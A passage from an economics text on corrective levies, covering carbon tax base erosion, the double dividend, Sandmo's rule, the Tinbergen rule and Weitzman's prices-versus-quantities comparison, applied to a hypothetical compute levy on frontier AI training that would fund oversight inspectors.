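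How much revenue the tax lost by reducing emissions depends on which estimate is right. If it cut emissions by a quarter, it would have raised a third more money had nobody responded, but if it cut them by 6.2%, it would have raised only about 7% more.

Studies of the carbon tax that the Canadian province of British Columbia introduced in 2008 find a modest effect on emissions. Murray and Rivers (2015), in *British Columbia's revenue-neutral carbon tax*, reviewed statistical studies and economic simulations and concluded that the tax had reduced emissions to 5–15% below what they would otherwise have been. Pretis (2022), in *Does a Carbon Tax Reduce CO2 Emissions?*, compared the province with the rest of Canada and found a 5% reduction in transport emissions but no detectable fall in total emissions. Normal variation in a provincial economy could easily hide a small effect on the total, so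 this result does not rule out the lower end of Murray and Rivers' range.

The broadest evidence comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations on the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt et al., 2024), which combined 80 evaluations of 21 carbon taxes and trading schemes. It included only studies that estimated what emissions would have been without the carbon price. At least 17 of the 21 policies reduced emissions. The statistically significant reductions ranged from 5% to 21%, or from 4% to 15% after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour studies that find an effect.

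On these figures, the taxes have shrunk their own base only moderately. A cut of 4–15% is much smaller than the 83% fall in Britain's carbon price support receipts between 2015–16 and 2027–28, so most of a decline that large must have other causes, such as subsidies for renewable power, pollution rules and cheaper technology. However, most of the studies cover low prices and only a few years, so they provide little evidence about what a price of several hundred euros a tonne would do over decades.

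### Repeal in British Columbia

British Columbia lost its carbon tax revenue because it abolished the tax on 1 April 2025, the same day that Canada's federal government stopped requiring provinces to charge consumers for carbon, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Carbon tax elimination* (2025). The province had expected the tax to raise just over C$2.5 billion in 2024–25. Abolishing it left a budget gap of about C$1.5 billion, after the C$995 million the province saved by ending a tax credit that compensated households, according to the Lethbridge Herald's *End of consumer carbon tax leaves $1.5-billion hole in B.C. budget* (2025).

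In its last year, the tax raised C$2.5 billion at a rate of C$80 a tonne, which implies that people and firms were still paying for about 31 million tonnes of emissions. If the tax had cut emissions by 5–15%, as Murray and Rivers estimated, those cuts were reducing the province's revenue by between C$0.1 billion and C$0.4 billion a year. They made that estimate when the rate was C$30, and the effect at C$80 may have been larger. Even so, the province lost several times as much revenue from repeal as from the emissions cuts, and repeal also removed the tax's incentive to cut emissions.

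In the accounting used for other levies, repeal is an extreme case of a falling rate. A vote can take the rate to zero in a day, whereas inflation weakens a frozen tax gradually. British Columbia repealed its carbon tax while it was still raising about as much as it ever had. Britain's abolition of carbon price support comes after most of the base has disappeared and leaves another carbon price in place.

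### When the target is zero

Pigou's rate usually leaves some activity to tax, but a government that aims for zero emissions wants to end the taxed activity. A carbon tax that helps it reach that goal will eventually raise nothing, however high the rate, because no emissions will be left to tax.

Britain's legal target is net zero by 2050, which allows some emissions to continue if trees or machines remove an equal amount from the air. A carbon tax could still raise money from those emissions, but the government may also have to pay for the removals. If it paid the same price for each tonne removed as it charged for each tonne emitted, the removals would use up all the tax revenue at net zero.

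The OBR projects that Britain's direct carbon taxes and levies, including the trading scheme, will fall from 0.1% of GDP in 2030–31 (about £3 billion a year at the present size of the economy) to almost nothing by 2075–76. Over the same period, it projects that all the taxes affected by the move to net zero, of which fuel duty is by far the most important, will fall from 1.6% of GDP to 0.5%. Todd and colleagues found that taxes with some link to emissions raised over £50 billion in 2022–23, around 5% of all government receipts.

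A national treasury can absorb a loss of this size if it has time to plan. The OBR expects tax and other receipts to stay at about 41% of GDP over the next 50 years, because other taxes grow slightly. It is far more worried about public spending, which it projects will rise from 40% to 49% of GDP. HMRC likewise says that a "shortfall" in Landfill Tax revenue is no cause for concern, because the tax exists to keep waste out of landfill. Sweden can also be relaxed about losing carbon tax revenue, because the money goes into the general budget and no public service depends on it alone.

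## The double dividend: when revenue counts as a second benefit

A levy whose proceeds go into the general budget lets the government lower other taxes, which do damage of their own. An income tax makes extra work less rewarding, so some people work fewer hours, and the country loses output worth more than the effort of producing it. If a pollution levy replaces part of the income tax, it seems to bring two benefits, less pollution and more work, which economists call the double dividend. Most research since the mid-1990s suggests that governments should not set corrective levies higher when they need money, although the double dividend implies that they should.

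### Two versions of the claim

The excess burden of a tax is what taxpayers lose beyond the money they pay. In a 1967 article called "Excess Benefit", the American economist Gordon Tullock pointed out that a tax on a harmful activity can have an excess benefit instead, because it both raises money and prevents harm. David Pearce, a British environmental economist, popularised the phrase "double dividend" in a 1991 article on carbon taxes. Pearce and the American economist Wallace Oates both thought that the high excess burden of existing taxes strengthened the case for environmental ones, according to *Environmental Levies and Distortionary Taxation* (Bovenberg and de Mooij, 1994). That paper did more than any other to turn economists against this view.

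In 1995 Lawrence Goulder of Stanford University distinguished a weak form of the claim from a strong one. The petrol levy from the first section illustrates both. A tax of $1 a gallon cuts a town's purchases from 1,000 gallons a day to 800 and raises $800 a day. The town could send every resident an equal cheque, or it could cut its tax on wages by $800. The cheques would not make work more rewarding. Suppose each dollar of wage tax costs residents the dollar itself plus 25 cents of damage from discouraged work. Cutting the wage tax then saves $200 a day that the cheques would not.

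The weak form claims only that using the revenue to cut a harmful tax is better than handing it out in equal sums. Few economists dispute this, and Bovenberg and de Mooij confirm it in their model. They add that a government gives up the saving if its environmental policy raises no money. Giving polluters free permits, for example, is in effect a fixed gift to them.

The strong form claims that replacing wage tax with the levy leaves residents no worse off, even before counting the benefit of cleaner air. If so, even someone who did not mind exhaust fumes would prefer the levy as a way to raise $800, and governments could introduce a levy without knowing how much harm the activity does.

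### Why the strong form usually fails

The levy costs the town's drivers more than the $800 they pay, because they also give up 200 gallons that were each worth up to $1 more to them than the pre-tax price. Losing those gallons costs them about $100, so they are about $900 worse off, and the town has only $800 to give back.

More expensive petrol also discourages work, as a wage tax does, because an hour's pay now buys less. Economists call this the tax-interaction effect, and it adds to the harm from a wage tax that has already discouraged too much work in the town. The strong form looks plausible before we count this effect, because the cut in wage tax saves $200 and the lost petrol costs only $100. But if a dollar lost to higher petrol prices discourages work as much as a dollar of wage tax, the $900 loss does another $225 of damage.

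| Effect of the levy and the wage tax cut | Dollars a day |
|---|---|
| Drivers give up petrol they valued above its cost | −100 |
| Lower wage tax encourages work | +200 |
| Dearer petrol discourages work | −225 |
| Result before counting pollution | −125 |
| Less harm from pollution | +200 |
| Overall result | +75 |

The levy is still worth having, but only because it reduces pollution. Someone who did not mind the fumes should oppose it.

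Base erosion explains why the two effects on work do not cancel out. If drivers had kept buying 1,000 gallons, they would have paid $1,000 in levy and got $1,000 back through lower wage taxes. Work would have been as rewarding as before, but the air would have been just as dirty. Because drivers buy less, the levy raises less than it costs them, so the tax cut can't fully compensate them. If purchases had fallen to 600 gallons, drivers would have lost $800 and the town would have had only $600 to return. The damage to work would have exceeded the saving by $50 instead of $25.

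Bovenberg and de Mooij reach the same conclusion in a more general model. Households choose how much to work and how to divide their spending between a clean good and a dirty one. The government raises its levy on the dirty good and uses the proceeds to cut the tax on wages, keeping its own spending constant. In their formula, the fall in employment is proportional to three things: the levy already in force, how readily people switch from the dirty good to the clean one, and how strongly their working hours respond to pay. If any of these is zero, a small increase in the levy does not change employment. Introducing a small levy where there was none therefore does not reduce employment, because there is no existing levy revenue to erode.

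Their explanation is that a levy on one good is a narrow tax, which people can partly escape by buying something else. A wage tax covers everything that wages can buy, so people can't avoid it by switching goods. Switching away from the taxed good makes the air cleaner, but everyone breathes that air however little they work, while the levy reduces what workers can buy with their pay.

Ian Parry separated the two effects on work in a 1995 article, and the distinction is now standard. *Economic Impacts of Environmental Policies*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, explains that the strong form holds only if the gain from cutting other taxes outweighs both the cost of reducing pollution and the tax-interaction effect. Theoretical models indicate that the gain is not large enough under neutral conditions.

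If people used petrol mainly for days out, a levy on petrol would make leisure more expensive and might encourage work. The result also depends on people working more when their pay rises, which most of the studies that Bovenberg and de Mooij relied on had found. The strong form can also hold if the existing tax system is badly designed and the levy happens to shift the burden away from the most damaging taxes. But the government could then get the same benefit by reforming those taxes without a levy. Goulder thought the theoretical case against the strong form was not conclusive, and he described the results of computer simulations as mixed. Fullerton and colleagues call the economic argument for a double dividend "far from clear" and advise governments to justify environmental taxes by the environmental gains.

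### The best rate when other taxes do damage

The $1.25 that residents lose for each dollar of wage tax is the marginal cost of public funds. If a levy discourages work as much as a wage tax that leaves people equally worse off, the best rate is

marginal external cost ÷ marginal cost of public funds.

In the linear example used earlier, each unit does 60 of harm. The best rate is then 60 ÷ 1.25 = 48. At that rate, the levy raises 1,536 and people buy 32 units, instead of the 20 they would buy at Pigou's rate of 60.

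The rule follows from adding up the effects of raising the levy t by one unit. Buyers give up one unit of the good, which did 60 of harm but was worth t more to them than it cost to produce, so society gains 60 − t. Revenue changes by 80 − 2t, and each extra unit of revenue avoids 0.25 of damage from wage tax. Buyers also pay one more unit of money on each of the 80 − t units they still buy, and each unit of money they lose this way does 0.25 of damage by discouraging work. The net gain to society is 60 − 1.25t, which is zero when t is 48.

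| Levy before the increase | Gain from less harm | Effect of the change in revenue | Effect of higher prices on work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | +20 | −20 | 60 |
| 20 | 40 | +10 | −15 | 35 |
| 40 | 20 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| 48 | 12 | −4 | −8 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | −10 | −5 | −15 |

At a rate of zero, the two effects on work cancel out. Above zero, the effect of higher prices always exceeds any gain from revenue, and the gap widens as the rate rises because each lost purchase loses more revenue. At Pigou's rate, a small increase brings no net benefit in the taxed market and still costs 15 elsewhere. Lowering the levy from 60 to 48 allows 12 more units that do more harm than they are worth, which costs 72 but saves 162 through the effects on work.

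Bovenberg and de Mooij interpret this as competition between public goods. A clean environment costs money, much as schools and roads do, so when raising money is expensive, society should buy a little less of each. If the marginal cost of public funds were 1.5, the best levy in the example would be 40. In a companion paper, de Mooij and Bovenberg (1994) state that the case for environmental taxes is weaker if existing taxes do a lot of damage. Pearce and Oates had concluded the opposite.

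But a lower levy doesn't necessarily mean more pollution. *Environmental Levies and Distortionary Taxation: Pigou, Taxation, and Pollution*, a later response to Bovenberg and de Mooij, argues that the emphasis on tax rates is misguided. If a government needs more money and raises the tax on wages, people have less to spend on everything, including the dirty good, so pollution could fall along with the best levy on it.

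### Sandmo's two terms

The Norwegian economist Agnar Sandmo had combined Pigou's problem with Ramsey's in 1975. He asked how a government should set taxes on goods if it has to raise a given sum and one of the goods does harm. If m is the marginal cost of public funds, his answer for the harmful good is

best rate = (1 − 1/m) × revenue term + (1/m) × marginal external cost.

In the simplest case, where the price of one good does not affect demand for the others, the revenue term is the price of the good divided by its elasticity, as in Ramsey's rule. Economists call the result additivity because the harm adds a term to the tax the government would have charged anyway. That term appears only in the tax on the good that causes the harm. If petrol pollutes, the government should charge for the pollution through the petrol tax, and has no reason to add a charge to garages or tyres.

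With m at 1.25, the revenue term is weighted 20% and the harm 80%. In the linear example, the corrective part is again 48. At the best rate, the price is about 73 and the elasticity 2.75, so the revenue term is about 27, and a fifth of that adds about 5. The best rate is therefore about 53, which raises 1,422.

The answer is 48 if the levy discourages work as much as a wage tax does, which removes its advantage as a source of revenue. It is 53 if the levy has no effect on work or on any other taxed activity. A levy should therefore include a revenue term if the good is better to tax than wages. The government's need for money does not justify the term by itself, because the government could tax wages instead.

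Sandmo's formula gives one best rate for a levy with two purposes, a compromise between the best rate for correction and the best rate for revenue. In the linear example, these are 60 for correction alone and 40, the revenue peak, for revenue alone. As public funds become more costly, the best rate moves from 60 towards 40. If each unit did only 20 of harm, the best rate would be about 27, which is higher than the harm. The revenue purpose thus lowers the levy on a very harmful good and raises it on a mildly harmful one. The formula doesn't guarantee in either case that the levy will raise the sum a particular public service needs.

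The corrective part of a levy is also hard to identify in practice. *Second-Best Pigouvian Taxation* argues that a "purely environmental" part of a tax is often impossible to isolate, because working hours, purchases and environmental quality all affect one another. A finance minister would need to know a great deal about all three to say that 48 of a levy of 53 is for the environment and the rest is for revenue.

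### The case for the full corrective rate

Some economists think the full corrective rate is right after all, provided the government also adjusts its income tax. Kaplow (2006), in *Optimal Control of Externalities in the Presence of Income Taxation*, considers a government that introduces a levy and changes the income tax so that people at every level of earnings are exactly as well off as before, counting both the higher prices and the reduced harm. Earning more or less then brings the same reward as before, so nobody has a reason to change their hours. The government is left with a surplus that it can share among everyone.

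In the petrol example, the surplus would be $100 a day, the same net gain as when the levy was the only tax. The government in Bovenberg and de Mooij's model could not make this adjustment, because it can only change a single flat tax rate on wages. Kaplow's result requires an income tax flexible enough to offset the levy at each level of earnings. It also requires that people's choice between petrol and other goods doesn't depend on how much they work.

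Jacobs and de Mooij (2015), in *Pigou meets Mirrlees*, defend the full rate in a different way, although de Mooij had earlier helped establish the case for a lower one. They start from a model by the economist James Mirrlees, in which the government taxes income to redistribute it. A government that only needed revenue could charge every adult the same fixed sum, which nobody could avoid by working less. The government in the model accepts the damage done by an income tax because the tax takes more from people who earn more.

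Suppose the government raises its income tax until the last unit of revenue causes 0.25 of damage and makes incomes more equal, a benefit the government values at 0.25. The two effects cancel, so the marginal cost of public funds is one. Dividing the harm by one leaves it unchanged, and the best levy in the linear example is 60 again. The earlier calculation counted the damage from the wage tax but left out the benefit of more equal incomes.

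The argument depends on the government being able to raise or lower a fixed payment to everyone. Jacobs and de Mooij find that without this non-distorting source of revenue, the marginal cost of public funds may be above or below one, depending on how much the government values redistribution. The best levy may then be below or above the harm. *Pigou Meets Mirrlees* (2011), an earlier version of their paper, makes another exception for polluting goods or environmental quality that complement leisure more than clean goods do.

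*Externalities and Distributive Taxation* attributes to Kaplow, and to Jacobs and de Mooij, the view that corrective taxes bring a single dividend. Real income taxes result from political bargaining, and it's hard to know whether the last unit of tax is worth the damage it does, so a government can't simply divide the harm by an estimate such as 1.25. The two sides differ only on whether to set the levy at the full harm or somewhat below it, and neither accepts the damage other taxes do as a reason to set it higher.

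### Benefit for each dollar raised

In most of this research, revenue matters only for its effect on other taxes. The money itself counts as neither a cost nor a benefit, since taxpayers lose what the government gains. Kotchen (2022), in *Taxing Externalities*, argues that economists should also report the size of a corrective tax's gain relative to its revenue. Many voters and politicians regard a new tax as a cost, and collecting and spending the money can be wasteful, so a small gain may not be worth moving a large sum.

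Economists once recommended a tax on aircraft noise in the United States, estimating a net gain of $13 million a year, but they did not report the revenue. Kotchen calculates it as $851 million, so the net gain would have been about 1.5 cents for each dollar raised. If administration had cost much more than 1.5% of the revenue, the tax would have done more harm than good.

Kotchen gives ratios for several other levies. For the carbon taxes he assumes both a tax and a climate cost of $50 a tonne.

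| Levy | Net gain per unit of revenue |
|---|---|
| Sugary drinks, United States | 0.36 |
| London congestion charge, first year | 1.06 |
| London congestion charge, second year | 0.69 |
| Carbon tax on coal | 12.1 |
| Carbon tax on natural gas | 0.36 |
| Carbon tax on diesel | 0.05 |
| Carbon tax on petrol | −0.05 |

All of these except London's are estimates of what a tax would do. London also collected about £70 million a year in penalties from drivers who did not pay, and counting these as revenue lowers its ratios to 0.5 and 0.4.

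The ratio is higher if each unit does more harm or if buyers respond more strongly. Both are true of coal. Raising the carbon tax by 1% from $45 a tonne would cut coal use by about 1.15%, so revenue from coal would fall. In Kotchen's central estimate, that revenue peaks at a tax of about $30 a tonne. The same 1% increase would cut petrol use by only 0.07%. Petrol has a negative ratio because American drivers already pay 56 cents a gallon in tax, slightly more than the 53 cents of harm that Kotchen attributes to pollution. He leaves out congestion and accidents, which would justify a higher tax.

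The ratio for coal is probably too high. Kotchen's model treats each fuel separately, so it leaves out the extra gas that power companies burn when they cut back on coal. British power companies switched from coal to gas when Britain taxed the carbon in both fuels, and a tax on coal alone would encourage that switch even more.

For a straight demand curve and a constant cost of production, with no existing tax, the ratio is

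(2 × harm − levy) ÷ (2 × (highest levy − levy)),

where the highest levy is the one at which people stop buying altogether. In the linear example that is 80. With harm and levy both at 60, the ratio is 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. With both at 20, it is 20 ÷ 120, or about 0.17. Each levy raises 1,200, but the first brings a gain of 1,800 and the second a gain of only 200. The more harmful good is a much better target for a corrective levy, while a treasury that wanted stable revenue would prefer the other one, which leaves more of the tax base in place.

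If the ratio is above one, the levy would be worth having even if the government "burned" all the revenue, in Kotchen's phrase. A carbon tax of $50 on all four fuels would produce a gain of about $132 billion a year and raise $152 billion in revenue, so its ratio is slightly below one. The ratio would rise to 1.84 if the government charged only the amount by which the carbon tax exceeded existing taxes on each fuel, because revenue would fall by more than half while the gain would hardly change.

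### When the money pays for oversight

A compute levy that funded a new oversight body would not lower any other tax, so the usual argument for a second dividend would not apply. The levy could still raise prices and discourage work, and its second benefit would have to come from the oversight.

In the petrol example, residents gain $75 a day overall if the town uses the $800 to cut wage tax. If it spends the money on inspectors instead, residents give up the $800 tax cut and the further $200 that a lower wage tax would save them. The inspectors must therefore be worth more than $1,000 a day to be the better use of the money, which is also what they would cost residents if wage tax funded them. The second benefit is the value of the oversight minus the cost of funding it another way, so inspection worth $1,500 a day would give a second benefit of $500. On Jacobs and de Mooij's view, the inspectors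 would only need to be worth more than $800, provided the town's wage tax was already at its best level.

Supporters of a levy can claim this $500 only if nobody would otherwise pay for the inspectors. A government that considered them worth $1,500 could hire them with money from wage tax and use the levy to cut wage tax by the same amount, leaving residents in the same position. If the government would have hired them anyway, the levy saves taxpayers $1,000 but adds no oversight. Faivre and Cen observe that much of the capacity for AI oversight lacks funds, which suggests that the government would not always hire them. The case for tying the money to oversight is then political, because voters or legislators might accept a charge on AI developers for this purpose even if they would refuse to pay through general taxation.

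The need to pay for inspectors is a poor reason to set the levy higher than the harm from AI development. Companies mostly buy compute to produce something else, and economists generally advise against taxing such inputs just to raise revenue. Sandmo's revenue term should therefore add little to a compute levy, and the harm would have to justify most of the rate.

Kotchen's ratio would help show how much of the levy's value depends on the oversight body. If developers responded strongly and each operation did a lot of harm, the levy might be worth having even if the body achieved nothing. If the levy hardly slowed frontier training, it would resemble the tax on aircraft noise, and nearly all its value would depend on what the inspectors did with the money. Without a reliable estimate of the marginal external cost of frontier training, nobody can calculate the ratio for a compute levy.

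If inspection made each operation less dangerous, the marginal external cost would also fall, and the corrective levy should fall with it. In the linear example, a drop in harm from 60 to 30 a unit would lower Pigou's rate to 30 and raise revenue from 1,200 to 1,500, because the old rate was above the one that raises the most revenue. A drop from 40 to 20 would reduce revenue from 1,600 to 1,200, and the inspectors would lose a quarter of their funding.

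## The Tinbergen rule: one instrument and two targets

Sandmo's formula gives the best single rate for a levy with two purposes, but a government that sets that rate may still miss both of its targets. In the linear example, his rate of about 53 raises 1,422 and leaves purchases at about 27 units. A government that had promised its inspectors 1,500 and wanted people to buy only 20 units would miss both targets. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen set out the general problem in *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952). His rule is that a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has independent fixed targets. Tobin (1989), in *On the Theory of Macroeconomic Policy*, credits Tinbergen with founding the subject.

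### Two equations and one unknown

A target is a value that the government wants a variable to reach, and an instrument is something it controls, such as a tax rate. A forecaster takes the tax rate as known and works out the revenue. Tinbergen (1952) explained in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies* that a policymaker has the reverse problem of starting with the desired results and working out how to set the instruments.

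Suppose that revenue R and quantity Q each change in a straight line with the levy t:

R = a + b × t

Q = c + d × t

The letters a, b, c and d are fixed numbers that describe the market. To reach a revenue target, the government has to set t at (R − a) ÷ b. To reach a quantity target, it has to set t at (Q − c) ÷ d. These are two different numbers except by coincidence. A second instrument, z, adds a second unknown:

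R = a + b × t + e × z

Q = c + d × t + f × z

These equations have exactly one solution for t and z unless b × f − d × e is zero, which happens when both instruments affect revenue and quantity in the same proportions. This would be true of a levy on importers and another on retailers of the same good, because buyers respond only to the sum of the two. Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett (2011), in *The theory of economic policy*, therefore treat having enough instruments as necessary but not sufficient, since the instruments must also have separate effects.

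In the linear example, people buy 80 − t units and revenue is t × (80 − t). Only a levy of 60 brings purchases down to 20 units, and it raises 1,200. Only a levy of 30 or 50 raises 1,500, and these leave purchases at 50 or 30 units, so no levy can both cut purchases to 20 units and raise 1,500. If a minister divided 1,500 by 20 and charged 75 a unit, people would buy only 5 units and the levy would raise 375. One levy can reach two fixed targets only if the same rate happens to achieve both, as a levy of 60 does for 20 units and revenue of 1,200.

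Counting instruments also assumes that the equations stay the same when policy changes. The American economist Robert Lucas objected in 1976 that people anticipate policy and adjust to it, so a government cannot treat their behaviour as fixed. AI developers who expected a levy might train large models before it started, as cigarette makers in the Philippines increased production ahead of tax rises. Acocella and his co-authors accept that the objection applies to Tinbergen's original model, but argue that private reactions don't generally cancel out a policy.

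### A minimum and a maximum

Governments can usually accept a range of revenues and quantities. An oversight body needs enough money to do its work, and a safety regulator wants to limit risky activity. Suppose the levy has to raise at least 1,000 and allow at most 20 units. The limit on quantity requires a levy of 60 or more, and the minimum revenue requires one between about 15.5 and 64.5. Any levy from 60 to about 64.5 therefore meets both targets, although the government has only one instrument.

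The stricter the limit on quantity, the less revenue the government can ask for.

| Most units allowed | Lowest levy that achieves this | Most revenue available |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| 30 | 50 | 1,500 |
| 20 | 60 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 70 | 700 |

The range of workable rates also moves with demand. If people wanted 10 fewer units at every price, only a levy of 50 would raise 1,000 from at most 20 units, and if demand fell further, no levy would. If they wanted 20 more units at every price, any levy from 80 to about 88.7 would work, but a levy left at 60 would allow 40 units, twice the limit, while raising far more than the government needed. Growing demand for compute would therefore increase revenue but make the limit on training harder to meet, unless the government kept raising the rate.

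### Theil's compromise

When no levy meets both targets, the government can still look for the one that comes closest. The Dutch econometrician Henri Theil proposed that policymakers minimise a loss function, a formula that adds up how badly each result misses its target. Acocella and his co-authors point out that this method gives an answer even when there are fewer instruments than targets.

With targets of 1,500 and 20 units, a levy of 50 raises the right sum but allows 10 units too many, and a levy of 60 allows the right quantity but raises 300 too little. Suppose the government considers these two misses equally bad, and that a miss twice as large is four times as bad. The loss is then

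((1,500 − R) ÷ 300)² + ((Q − 20) ÷ 10)².

It equals one when the levy is 50 or 60. It is lowest, at about 0.42, when the levy is about 55.4, which raises 1,364 and leaves 24.6 units. If the government gave the second term four times as much weight, the best levy would rise to about 57.8.

Squaring the deviation from each target is convenient, but it describes an oversight body's needs poorly. Losing 136 out of 1,500 might mean a few unfilled posts, while losing 500 might mean closing a laboratory that the other inspectors need in order to work. The formula also counts a surplus as a loss. The weights are a political choice, and a finance minister and a safety regulator would choose different ones.

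### One target or two

The two targets of a compute levy may not be independent, because the revenue is meant to reduce the same risk as the slowdown. Suppose the units in the linear example are units of frontier training. Each causes 60 of harm if nobody inspects it, and inspection reduces that harm. The table compares two assumptions about how much harm an inspector can prevent.

| Levy | Units | Revenue | Total harm if each 40 spent cuts harm per unit by 1 | Total harm if each 30 spent cuts harm per unit by 1 |
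|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 | 267 |
| 50 | 30 | 1,500 | 675 | 300 |
| 60 | 20 | 1,200 | 600 | 400 |

If inspection is less effective, raising the levy from 40 to 60 halves the amount of training but reduces total harm by only a quarter, because the inspectors lose a quarter of their money. If inspection is more effective, the same increase raises total harm by 50%. A government that cared only about total harm would have a single target, so one levy would be enough. It would use both revenue and quantity to reduce harm, and the best rate would depend on how much harm the inspectors could prevent with the money.

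This works only if money for inspection and limits on training can replace each other. An inspection body with half its budget may be unable to examine a frontier model at all, so it may need some minimum revenue whatever happens to training. Inspectors also can't reduce dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for, and a limit on training may be the only protection against those. In either case the government has two targets again. The harm figures leave out what the training is worth to developers and their customers, which a government would have to weigh against the risk.

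### Why uncertain effects favour more instruments

Even a government with one target may want several instruments. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, found that when policymakers do not know how strongly their instruments work, the best policy generally uses all of them.

For example, suppose the government wants to cut an activity by 60 units and expects each unit of levy to cut it by one unit, with a standard deviation of one third of a unit. A levy of 60 would be right on average, but the larger the levy, the more uncertain the size of the cut. To minimise the expected squared miss, the government should set the levy at 54 and accept an expected cut 6 units short of the target. The typical miss is then about 19 units. The Banque de France explains the intuition with a comparison by Jerome Powell of the US Federal Reserve, who would start with a smaller dose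 of a medicine if its strength were uncertain.

If a second instrument has the same expected effect and uncertainty as the levy, but its errors are unrelated to the levy's, the best policy sets each at about 28, and the typical miss drops to about 14 units. An investor reduces risk in the same way by holding two different shares instead of one. This benefit would disappear if both instruments failed for the same reason.

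The errors of a compute levy and a licence should be at least partly unrelated, because the levy's effect depends on how much developers are willing to pay and the licence's effect depends on whether they obey it. Moving training abroad would defeat both, so using them together gives little protection against leakage.

Brainard's argument for caution needs care where the harm could be severe, because squaring the distance from the target treats too much training and too little as equally bad. If too much were far more dangerous than too little, the government should respond to uncertainty with a stronger policy, even though a weaker one is often called the cautious choice.

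### What counts as a second instrument

A cap on frontier training lets the government control quantity separately from the levy. Suppose it issues permits for 20 units and charges a levy of 50 per unit. Developers would buy 30 units at that rate but can get only 20, so the levy raises 1,000. As long as the cap binds, raising the levy does not erode its base. Training stays at 20 units for any levy up to 60, and developers cut back further only above that.

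However, no cap would raise 1,500 from 20 units. Developers value those units at 1,400 more than they cost to produce, so even a government that could charge a different price for each unit would collect no more than that. With a single price, it could collect at most 1,200. Auctioning the permits does not raise that maximum, because a developer who pays a levy of 50 on each unit will bid at most 10 for the permit.

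A licence for large training runs can work in much the same way, with the regulator refusing permission for runs above a certain size or for developers that don't meet safety conditions. It can also be easier to enforce than a levy. Weitzman notes in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that it sometimes costs little to check whether a polluter has met a standard but a lot to measure its emissions. The pollution that seeps from an open-pit mine is very hard to record, but an inspector can see whether the mine has installed the required equipment.

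Whether developers should be able to trade permits is a separate question. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed limits can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. Training runs may well not be perfect substitutes. If one developer bought everyone's permits and trained one enormous model, the total would stay at 20 units, but the danger might be greater than from ten smaller models. A limit on each run would prevent that.

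A two-rate schedule charges a high rate on training above a threshold and a low rate on all other compute. In the example, a rate of 60 on frontier training reduces it to 20 units and raises 1,200. If developers and their customers also use 600 units of other compute, and hardly respond to a small charge, a rate slightly above 0.5 on those units raises the missing 300. Whether the real base is large enough for this would have to be measured. The two rates are separate instruments only if the government can change one without the other, so a law that fixed the high rate at a multiple of the low one would leave it with a single instrument. Developers might also avoid the high rate by splitting a large run into parts below the threshold or by describing training as ordinary use.

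Fixed contributions from states would separate the targets most completely. A levy of 60 per unit would hold training at 20 units and raise 1,200, and states would add 300 from general taxation. If training fell further, the levy would raise less, but the contributions would stay the same.

### When a limit works better than a price

If the government knew everything about the market, a levy of 60 and a cap of 20 would have the same effect. Weitzman asked which is better when a regulator must choose before knowing what compliance will cost companies. A levy fixes the price of the activity but leaves the quantity uncertain, while a cap fixes the quantity and leaves the cost uncertain.

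In Weitzman's model, the expected advantage of a price over a quantity limit is

σ² × (c − h) ÷ (2 × c²).

Here c is how fast the cost of giving up one more unit rises as companies cut back, h is how fast the harm from one more unit rises as activity grows, and σ² measures the uncertainty about the cost. The price is better when c is larger than h, and the limit is better when h is larger. The regulator loses more by choosing the wrong one when uncertainty is greater.

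In the linear example, c is 1, because each further unit that developers give up is worth 1 more to them than the last. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 10 units higher or 10 units lower than expected. The table shows how much worse the result is, on average, than if the government had known demand in advance.

| Harm from one more unit | Loss with a levy of 60 | Loss with a cap of 20 |
|---|---|---|
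| Always 60 | 0 | 50 |
| Rises by 3 with each unit, reaching 60 at the 20th | 112.5 | 12.5 |
| 70 if demand is high, 50 if it is low | 50 | 0 |

When every unit does the same harm, the levy gives the right result whatever the demand, because it lets developers adjust how much they buy, which the cap prevents. They buy 30 units if training is worth more than expected and 10 if it is worth less, and each unit they buy is worth at least the harm it does.

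When harm rises steeply, 10 extra units do serious damage, and the cap prevents them. In the extreme case, harm jumps at a threshold, such as the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. Weitzman also imagines a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering airlines to supply them would be inefficient, but offering a price could bring too few, which would be a disaster.

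A cap can be better than a levy even if harm does not rise with quantity, as the last row of the table shows. Weitzman found that uncertainty about harm affects the choice only if it is correlated with uncertainty about cost. The two could be correlated in frontier training, because a technical breakthrough might make large models both more profitable and more dangerous. A fixed levy would then allow more training when limiting it mattered most.

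The argument for a price is strongest when it applies to many companies with different technologies, because those that can cut back cheaply do most of the cutting. Frontier AI developers are few and use similar chips and methods, so this advantage is likely to be small for a levy on compute.

Nobody knows how the harm from frontier training rises with compute. If each operation adds about the same risk, a levy is a better way to slow training than a limit on compute. If models become able to cause a catastrophe beyond a certain scale, a limit just below that scale is much safer, provided regulators know roughly where it is. The faster the government can correct its mistakes, the less Weitzman's comparison matters, because a levy set too low does damage only until the government raises it. But a legislature may take a year to change a tax rate, and a developer could finish a large training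 run in that time.

Using both instruments also protects revenue. Suppose again that the government needs at least 1,000 and wants at most 20 units, and that demand may be 10 units higher or lower than expected. No levy alone is sure to meet both targets, because it would have to be at least 70 to hold training to 20 units if demand were high, and at 70 nobody would buy anything if demand were low. A cap of 20 units with a levy of 50 raises 1,000 whether demand is high or low.

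### Which instrument should serve which target

Even when a solution exists under Tinbergen's rule, officials who adjust one policy at a time may never reach it. *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy* (Mundell, 1962) shows how this can happen in a country with a fixed exchange rate that wants full employment and a balance between the money flowing in and out. The country can change its interest rate and its government budget. Both affect spending, but the interest rate also attracts or repels foreign capital.

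Suppose the country has full employment but more money is leaving than coming in. If the government raises taxes to close the gap, people buy fewer imports, but jobs are at risk. The central bank then cuts the interest rate to protect jobs, capital leaves the country, and the gap ends up wider than before. Each further round makes matters worse. If the central bank instead raises the interest rate to close the gap, and the government cuts taxes to protect jobs, the gap shrinks and later rounds close it. Mundell concluded that each policy should be used for the target it affects most, relative to its effect on the other target.

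With a compute levy, the right pairing depends on what the second instrument is.

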